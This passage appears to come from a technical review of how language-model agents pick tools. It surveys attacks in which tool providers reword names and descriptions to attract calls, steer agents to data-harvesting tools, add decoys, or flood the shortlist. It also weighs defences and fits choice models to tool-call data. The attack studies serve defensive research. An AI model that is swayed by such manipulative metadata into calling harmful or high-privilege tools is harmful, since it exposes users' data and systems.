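In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) tuned tools' names and descriptions to attract calls, using the same ten groups of five equivalent tools as *BiasBusters*. The average tool's share of calls rose from about 20 percent to 82 percent for DeepSeek, 74 percent for GPT-OSS 20B, and between 34 and 51 percent for four other models. A fixed piece of sales text, the same for every tool, raised the share even more on five of the six models, so plain advertising can be as much of a problem as a tailored attack.

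*MPMA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested one MCP server against five equivalent ones, so an even split would give it 16.7 percent of calls. With blatant self-promotion, the server received every call in most settings. With subtler self-promotion, it received between 22 percent of calls (GPT-4o) and 92 percent (Gemini 2.5 Flash).

In both studies, the attacker gained business by promoting a tool that did the same job as its rivals. Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead promoted tools that collected users' personal details, in *Attractive Metadata Attack*. They report success rates of 81 to 95 percent across ten simulated scenarios and four models, with hardly any effect on the user's task. This is direct evidence that wording can steer an agent towards a harmful tool. They tested older models, such as GPT-4o-mini, and newer ones may resist better. In Anand and Chattaraj's test, Claude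 Opus 4.8 sent only about 1 percent of its calls to flawed tools, though nobody had tuned those tools to attract it.

Self-promotion can also backfire when it becomes common. Wang and colleagues offered five models eight time servers, six of which advertised themselves. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini always picked a plain one. If a model gave each description a fixed score, a description that beats plain rivals when it is the only advertisement should still beat them when others advertise too. Wang and colleagues' result resembles Gemini's preference for whichever kind of description was rarer in Li and colleagues' menus, but it comes from one kind of server and about ten requests.

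### Decoys that the model never calls

In each of these attacks, the tool that the attacker added or reworded gains the calls, so none of them shows that a decoy can push an agent to a risky tool without being called itself.

*MindGuard* (2025) describes a related threat. An attacker registers a tool that never runs, but its description leads the agent to call a legitimate tool for no good reason or give it harmful inputs. But the description influences the model through its content, not by making another tool look better in comparison.

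Suppose an agent can free up space by archiving files or by deleting them, and it deletes in 10 percent of runs. The attraction effect suggests that adding a true decoy, a second deletion tool that is plainly worse, could make the original look better. If the decoy raised the log-odds of deletion by 0.2 nats, the typical shift when Rajput and colleagues added an unrelated option to Jev's list, the deletion rate would rise to 12 percent. A shift of 0.5 nats would raise it to 15 percent. By contrast, praise that multiplied the odds by about 23, as Wang's did overall for nano, would raise it to 72 percent.

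An attacker who can write the risky tool's description therefore has little need for a decoy. Decoys would matter more if the risky tool belonged to someone else and the attacker could only add other tools alongside it. To test this, one could add the inferior deletion tool and use a harmless extra sentence as the control.

Adding working copies of the risky tool might also steer an agent towards it. With four extra copies and fixed scores, the deletion tools would together get 36 percent of calls instead of 10. If the model treats the copies as one option, the total stays at 10 percent. Jev's response to a paraphrased label was much closer to the second outcome.

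### Pushing safe tools off the shortlist

An attacker can also target the retriever. *ToolFlood* (2026) points out that an attack on wording works only if the agent picks the promoted tool over the others on the shortlist, and proposes hiding valid tools from the agent instead.

In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) measured how well such displacement works. They started with 300 tools and a retriever that shortlists ten for the model. In each of ten rounds, a program added up to five new tools to the registry, adapting them to the agent's previous choice. When the new tools were near-duplicates, the shortlist contained no suitable tool in 21 percent of trials after one round and 89 percent after ten.

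They also tested misleading distractors and tools with administrator access. A trial counts as a success only if the agent chooses acceptably in every round. From 1,000 trials, they calculated a 95 percent confidence upper bound on the true success rate. The next table gives these bounds in percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Tools added | No rounds | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading distractors | 81 | 50 | 20 |
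| Near-duplicates that crowd the shortlist | 81 | 55 | 20 |
| Administrator-level tools | 81 | 77 | 65 |

Yeon and colleagues emphasise the fall to 20 percent, but an agent has ten chances to fail in those trials, so the one-round figures are a fairer comparison with accuracy on an ordinary menu. The adaptive program is also a harsh test. The ten-round bound was 37 percent when the distractors didn't adapt to the agent's choices.

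The results for administrator-level tools are the most directly relevant to risk. Given the bound of 65 percent, the agent chose at least one such tool in at least 35 percent of the ten-round trials. The added tool was the risky one, so this isn't a decoy effect either.

Keeping a suitable tool on the shortlist helps only partly. When Yeon and colleagues did this in the test with misleading distractors, the ten-round bound rose from 20 to 43 percent. The four models they tested have 4 to 14 billion parameters, so larger models might choose better from the same shortlists.

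### Rules for descriptions

A registry could replace free text with fixed fields for a tool's function and limits. Wang tested this on pairs of tools where the praised tool's numeric limit was too low. Nano picked the adequate tool in 49 percent of trials with ordinary descriptions plus praise, 75 percent with fields plus praise, and 88 percent with fields alone. With ordinary descriptions and no praise, it picked the adequate tool in 84 percent of trials, so the fields helped mainly by reducing the effect of the praise. For mini, only removing the praise helped. Somebody would have to verify the fields, since a provider could enter a false limit.

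Another defence is to have a model rewrite every description in neutral language. Sneh and colleagues found that this lowered the promoted tool's share from 82 to 49 percent for DeepSeek, but only from 74 to 63 percent for GPT-OSS. When the attacker prepared for the defence, the shares were 60 and 68 percent. The rewriting didn't change tool names, which may be why the promoted tool kept some of its advantage. Filtering out text that a language model rates as statistically unusual wouldn't work, because the promoted descriptions were rated about as normal as the originals.

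Telling the agent about advertising is less reliable. In Wang's exploratory trials, a "Sponsored" label cut the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 percentage points for four models but by 3 for DeepSeek. A warning in the instructions clearly affected only Claude, one of the five models tested.

Wang argues that registries must act because providers have every reason to use praise. Suppose N equivalent tools all carry praise that multiplies strength by κ. A provider that removes its praise then gets this share of calls:

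1 / (κ(N − 1) + 1)

With two tools and nano's κ of 23, the provider's share falls from 50 percent to 4 percent. But the formula assumes fixed scores. If agents switch to tools with plain descriptions when most descriptions are promotional, as three models did in the *MPMA* test, a provider could gain by removing the praise from its own description.

### Hiding tools and shuffling the list

The surest way to stop an agent from calling a risky tool is to leave it off the menu. Babu and Iyer counted how often risky tools were visible across all the steps of a task. The average was 207 when the model saw every tool, 41 when it saw only those whose preconditions held, and 0.7 with causal minimal filtering. They also describe a filter that hides high-impact tools until the user has authorised them, but they haven't tested it. This filter would need a risk label and a list of preconditions for every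 tool, and an attacker who wrote these could make a dangerous tool look harmless. Babu and Iyer recommend adding filtering to authorisation checks rather than replacing them.

Shuffling the list stops a provider from benefiting from a permanent place at the top, but it doesn't make the model choose more carefully. Wang's models mostly picked the first of two identical descriptions, so a harmful tool in a shuffled list of two would still get half the calls. Shuffling before every request would also disrupt the stable order that lets applications store and reuse the list. An application could limit this disruption by shuffling once per conversation.

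### Certified robustness

Yeon and colleagues used their bounds to compare defences. The table shows three of the five they tested, again in percent after ten rounds.

| Tools added | No defence | Merging duplicates before retrieval | Flagging suspicious descriptions | Training the model to resist injected instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading distractors | 20 | 22 | 26 | 30 |
| Near-duplicates | 20 | 45 | 24 | 33 |
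| Administrator-level tools | 65 | 67 | 82 | 77 |

Each defence works best against a different problem, and none raises the bound above 50 percent for distractors or near-duplicates. Flagging descriptions helps most with administrator-level tools, perhaps because their descriptions have to justify the extra access. Flagging could also block legitimate tools whose descriptions use the same phrases.

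These certificates put an upper bound on how safe a system can be, so they can show that it is fragile but not that it is robust. To show robustness, a developer needs a lower bound on the agent's success rate. If the agent made no mistakes in 1,000 trials, the developer could say with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than 0.3 percent of the time. That would hold only for added tools like those in the trials, and an attacker could write different ones.

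## Which utility models can be fitted to tool choices?

A utility estimated from tool calls is useful if it predicts new choices. When IIA fails, a plain logit may not do this, and its utility estimates depend on which menus were in the data.

Suppose a language model makes 60 percent of its calls to an email tool and 40 percent to a chat tool. When a copy of the email tool is added to the menu, the split becomes 30 percent email, 30 percent copy and 40 percent chat. A logit fitted to the menu of two makes the email tool 1.5 times as strong as chat, a utility of +0.41. A logit fitted to the menu of three makes it 0.75 times as strong, a utility of −0.29. Fitting one logit to equal numbers of runs from both menus gives a utility of about +0.07, which predicts neither menu well. It gives email 52 percent of calls in the menu of two, instead of the actual 60, and chat 32 percent in the menu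 of three, instead of the actual 40.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) illustrates the same problem with a survey question about the importance of family. A language model might give "very important" a probability of 84 percent and "not very important" 7 percent. If the researcher removes "not at all important", which had very little probability, those figures might become 75 and 15 percent. The odds of the first answer over the second fall from 12:1 to 5:1, so the gap in utility between them depends on whether "not at all important" is offered.

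### What a good fit to pairs shows

The best-known programme for fitting utilities to language models used only menus of two. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. They fitted a Thurstonian model, in which each outcome's utility varies from run to run around a mean μ with standard deviation σ:

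P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fitted utilities predicted held-out pairs more accurately for larger models, and cycles fell below 1 percent of sampled triples for the largest. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have formed coherent value systems.

These choices can't test IIA because they are all between pairs. The accuracy measure is also lenient, since a prediction counts as correct if it has the right favourite, even if the predicted share is 60 percent and the real one is 95.

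They also trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity, to predict the utility of an outcome that the model read on its own. For the largest models, the probes did nearly as well as the fitted utilities. This is some evidence of a score that doesn't depend on the alternatives, although a probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use when it chooses. When they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. That comes closer to a test on new menus, but it doesn't show whether the odds between options stay constant.

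Language models turn their internal scores, or logits, into probabilities with the same formula that the conditional logit model applies to utilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* therefore treats the logits as utilities that a researcher can observe directly. Any scores within one menu can be read as utilities in this way, so the reading is not evidence of a stable utility. The logits depend on the whole prompt, including the other options, and in that study they shifted when a plainly worse portfolio was added to the menu.

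Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders of each pair of options and interpret a model that always answers "A" as indifferent, because averaging improves the prediction of held-out pairs. But averaging would also improve the fit if a bonus for "A" were hiding a weak preference, so the improvement doesn't show that the model is indifferent.

In their reply, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) accept that the choices are coherent but question whether they matter in other tasks. The utilities they fitted themselves for seven models predicted 94.4 percent of held-out pairs on average. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Judges preferred the entry written for a high-ranked outcome to one written for a low-ranked outcome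 in 51.2 percent of decided comparisons (95 percent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). By contrast, when the models were urged to do well, the urged entry won 76.8 percent of comparisons. The objection matters less for tools, because the calls are themselves the behaviour a developer wants to predict, but it does count against treating a tool's utility as a goal that would guide the model in other tasks.

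In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) test an assumption related to the one made by Mazeika and colleagues. They gave six language models a description of a user's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotels in two ways. For example, if a model answers that the user would pay at most $400 for flight A and $460 for flight B, and both cost $350, it should also answer that B's price would have to rise by $60 to make the user indifferent between them. The answers disagreed persistently, particularly between the two kinds of question. The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same at every price, so a model could fail it and still rank the flights consistently. The disagreement is a reason not to fit a single utility model to both actual tool calls and answers to "Which tool is better?"

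### Choice models that relax IIA

An analyst who finds that IIA fails can use a less restrictive choice model, but such models generally have more parameters to estimate. The table compares the models for ten tools.

| Choice model | Numbers to estimate | Can adding a tool raise another's share? | Cycles in pairs | Menus that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | 9 | no | none | Pairs that link all the tools |
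| Nested logit, two nests of five | 11 | no | none | Pairs, if tools in the same nest differ in strength |
| Mixed logit, two components | 19 | no | mild | At least two menu sizes |
| Context-dependent | 89 | yes | any | All menus of two sizes, one of them neither 2 nor 10 |
| No restriction | 4,097 | yes | any | Every menu |

### Nested logit

For a nested logit, the researcher first sorts the tools into nests of close substitutes. The combined strength of a nest is

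V = (v₁^(1/λ) + v₂^(1/λ) + …)^λ

where v is the strength a tool has when it is the only one from its nest on the menu. Each nest gets calls in proportion to V, and within the nest each tool gets calls in proportion to v^(1/λ). The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the formula reduces to the plain logit. Near 0, exact copies split their calls and take almost none from tools outside the nest. If the second email tool is an exact copy and λ is 0.5, chat's share falls from 40 to 32 percent, compared with 25 percent under the plain logit.

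Rajput and colleagues' paraphrase test on the classifier Jev shows how to estimate λ from mean probabilities. Suppose the wrong label shares a nest with its paraphrase and the right label is alone in another.

- The paraphrase gets 12.4/23.6, or 0.53 times, the original's share.
- The nest's odds against the right label rise from 34.4/65.6 to 36.0/64.0, a factor of 1.073.
- The formula implies that this factor equals (1 + 0.53)^λ, so λ = ln 1.073 / ln 1.53, or about 0.17.

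Those two values reproduce the mean probabilities exactly, but the fit doesn't test the nested logit, because the model has as many parameters as data points. It would have fitted just as well if the right label had kept 60 percent. The estimates also depend on the averaging method. Averaging the changes in log-odds instead (+0.365 against the original wording and −0.110 against both wordings combined) gives a λ of 0.23 and a share ratio of 0.61. The paraphrase scored higher than the original on a quarter of the items, so no single ratio describes every item.

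A menu with only the right label and the paraphrase would test which model fits better. With a λ of 0.17, the paraphrase is nearly as strong on its own as the original, and should be chosen 32 percent of the time. If it had 0.53 times the original's strength, as in a plain logit, it should be chosen 22 percent of the time.

### Mixed logit

A mixed logit averages several plain logits, each with its own strengths and a weight w:

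P(i | S) = sum over components k of w_k × v_ik / (sum of v_jk over all j in S)

The components of a mixed logit can stand for different requests in pooled data, or for different ways a language model interprets one request. If email has much higher utility than chat in 60 percent of runs and much lower utility in the rest, chat is chosen about 40 percent of the time no matter how many email tools are added to the menu. With enough components, a mixed logit can approximate any random-utility model.

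The weights in a mixed logit have to stay the same in every menu. In the earlier hospital example, adding medical tools raised the chance that "Jordan" was a patient from 20 to 90 percent. That changes the weights, so a mixed logit can't represent it.

Jev's response to unrelated options rules out all random-utility models, including mixed and nested logits with any number of components or nests, because they all satisfy regularity. An unrelated news topic received at most 0.1 percent of the probability, so under regularity the two original labels can lose at most 0.1 percentage points in total. If the weaker label had at least 10 percent, the log-odds between the two can change by only about 0.01 nats, or 0.05 if the topic's share was really half a percent and was lost to rounding. Rajput and colleagues found typical changes of at least 0.21 nats on such items.

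### Context-dependent utilities

Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, let every option on the menu raise or lower the utility of every other:

P(x | S) = exp(sum of u_xz over all other z in S) / (sum over y in S of exp(sum of u_yz over all other z in S))

The number u_xz is the effect of z's presence on x. If each u_xz equals −ln v_z, where v_z is z's strength, the formula reduces to the plain logit. Otherwise the model can represent similarity, attraction and compromise effects, as well as cycles. *Choosing to Rank* (2018) explains that the model isn't a random-utility model, because an option's utility depends on the menu.

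The context-dependent model's main restriction is that effects add up. Adding C changes the log-odds of A against B by u_AC − u_BC, whatever else is on the menu. This assumption fails for repeated copies. Suppose chat's share stays at 40 percent when a second copy of the email tool is added, so the log-odds of chat against the first copy rise by 0.69. The model then adds another 0.69 for a third copy and predicts 47 percent for chat, but its share would stay at 40 percent if the three copies split the rest evenly. Jev's odds also moved less on long lists than this model would suggest. If each unrelated option had an independent effect of the size seen with four options, the typical shift at 255 options would be 2.9 nats, but the measured shift was 1.02 nats.

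Data from menus of a single size can't determine the effects in the context-dependent model. If A, B and C get 80, 10 and 10 percent when all three are available, the model is compatible with any pairwise choices. Even with data from every menu, three tools are too few to test the model, because it has five parameters for five free probabilities and always fits perfectly. With four tools it has 11 parameters for 17 free probabilities, so the data can contradict it.

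For larger sets of tools, Seshadri and colleagues propose a low-rank version that gives each tool two short lists of numbers, one for how other tools affect it and one for how it affects them. With 100 tools and lists of length two, this version has at most 396 free numbers instead of 9,899.

The context-dependent model also provides a test of IIA. The analyst fits it and the plain logit to the same choices, then doubles the gain in log-likelihood over the plain logit. If IIA holds, the result should follow a chi-square distribution with, for n tools, n(n − 2) degrees of freedom, which is 24 for six tools. In simulations with six options, the test wrongly rejected IIA slightly less than the intended 5 percent of the time. A similar test against the unrestricted model rejected IIA far too often in small samples.

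Seshadri and colleagues rejected IIA (p = 10⁻⁷) on two surveys of travel in the San Francisco area. The context-dependent model also predicted a held-out fifth of the choices better than plain and mixed logits did, and its low-rank versions did best. But the travellers had different options, so differences between people may explain some of the apparent menu effect. Assigning tool menus at random avoids this problem.

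Some choice models are designed specifically for cycles. The blade-chest model gives each tool one list of numbers for attack, t, and one for defence, c:

ln(P(x over y) / P(y over x)) = t_x · c_y − t_y · c_x

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. This formula can reproduce a cycle even when each tool loses one pairing 90 to 10. Seshadri and colleagues show that the formula is their own model restricted to pairs. Different sets of numbers therefore fit the same data equally well, and data on pairs alone don't determine choices from menus of three. The formula can predict pairwise choices, but it doesn't assign each tool a utility.

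### Testing a fit on new menus

The fairest way to compare these choice models is to fit them on some menus and predict others. Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026) do this in *Rigel-Ladon* for Laya, a small classifier that gives a probability for each option. Using questions with up to six options, they fitted a straight line to the log-odds of a right answer against the logarithm of the number of wrong options. The line predicted accuracy with 7 to 12 options to within 0.6 percentage points on average. IIA implies a slope of −1 if the wrong options are equally strong, but the fitted slopes were flatter, between −0.68 and −0.88, and fixing the slope at −1 gave errors of 3.1 points. On a pool of 35 labels from five different kinds of question, the method was off by 5 to 11 points.

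Whether a utility model appears to fit can depend on what the test measures. Khan and colleagues combined Laya's answers to pairs to predict its choices from longer lists. The predictions came within 4.7 points of its accuracy but missed the probabilities by 9 to 23 points. IIA clearly failed, because the log-odds of the right answer against a fixed rival rose by 0.24 to 2.07 nats each time the list doubled. A study that checked only accuracy could have missed most of this. The texts were synthetic and a language model wrote the labels, so these rates of increase may not hold for other material.

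There seems to be no comparable study of tool calls, but Li and colleagues' email menus allow a rough version. Gemini's coefficient for a fuller description was 1.59 when the menu had one fuller and one brief description. It was 3.50 when a second brief description was added, and −1.83 when a second fuller one was added instead. A context-dependent model therefore adds 1.91 to the coefficient for each extra brief description and subtracts 3.42 for each extra fuller one. The table compares this model's predictions for menus of five with those of a model that fixes the coefficient at the average of the three.

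| Tools with the fuller description | Measured | Fixed coefficient | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2.12 | 1.09 | 1.99 |
| 3 of 5 | −0.55 | 1.09 | −3.34 |

The context-dependent model gets both signs right, but it is almost exactly right for one menu and far off for the other, so its typical error is larger than the fixed coefficient's. The effects seem to weaken as they accumulate, as with copies and long lists. Because the coefficients pool 50 requests and have sampling errors, we can't tell from this comparison which model is better. It does show why an analyst shouldn't prefer the more flexible model just because it fits the original menus.

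A proper test could use six tools that all suit one request, two of them near-duplicates, which gives 57 menus of two or more tools. The analyst fits each choice model to the 15 pairs and 20 triples, which provide 55 free probabilities, excluding the no-call option. The plain logit has five free parameters and the context-dependent model has 29. Each fitted model then predicts the choices from the 22 larger menus. At 200 runs per menu, the test takes 11,400 model calls. The analyst should fit the models separately for each request.

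Even a perfect model can't predict noisy shares exactly, so a model's error should be compared with the noise ceiling, the best score that sampling noise allows. For a tool that gets 60 percent of calls, the share in 200 runs typically differs from the true probability by 3.5 points. If a choice model's predictions miss the observed shares by 6 points, the model's own error is √(6² − 3.5²), or about 4.9 points. If a choice model is already at the ceiling, a more complicated one can't predict the shares any better with that number of runs.

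The analyst should also report order effects separately from the utilities. Adding the paraphrase at the top of Jev's list raised the log-odds of the right label against the original wrong one by 0.57 nats, while adding it at the bottom raised them by 0.36. If λ is 0.23 in both cases, the paraphrase gets 1.1 times the original's share when it comes first and 0.61 times when it comes last. An analyst who fitted only one order would attribute the effect of the paraphrase's position to its wording.
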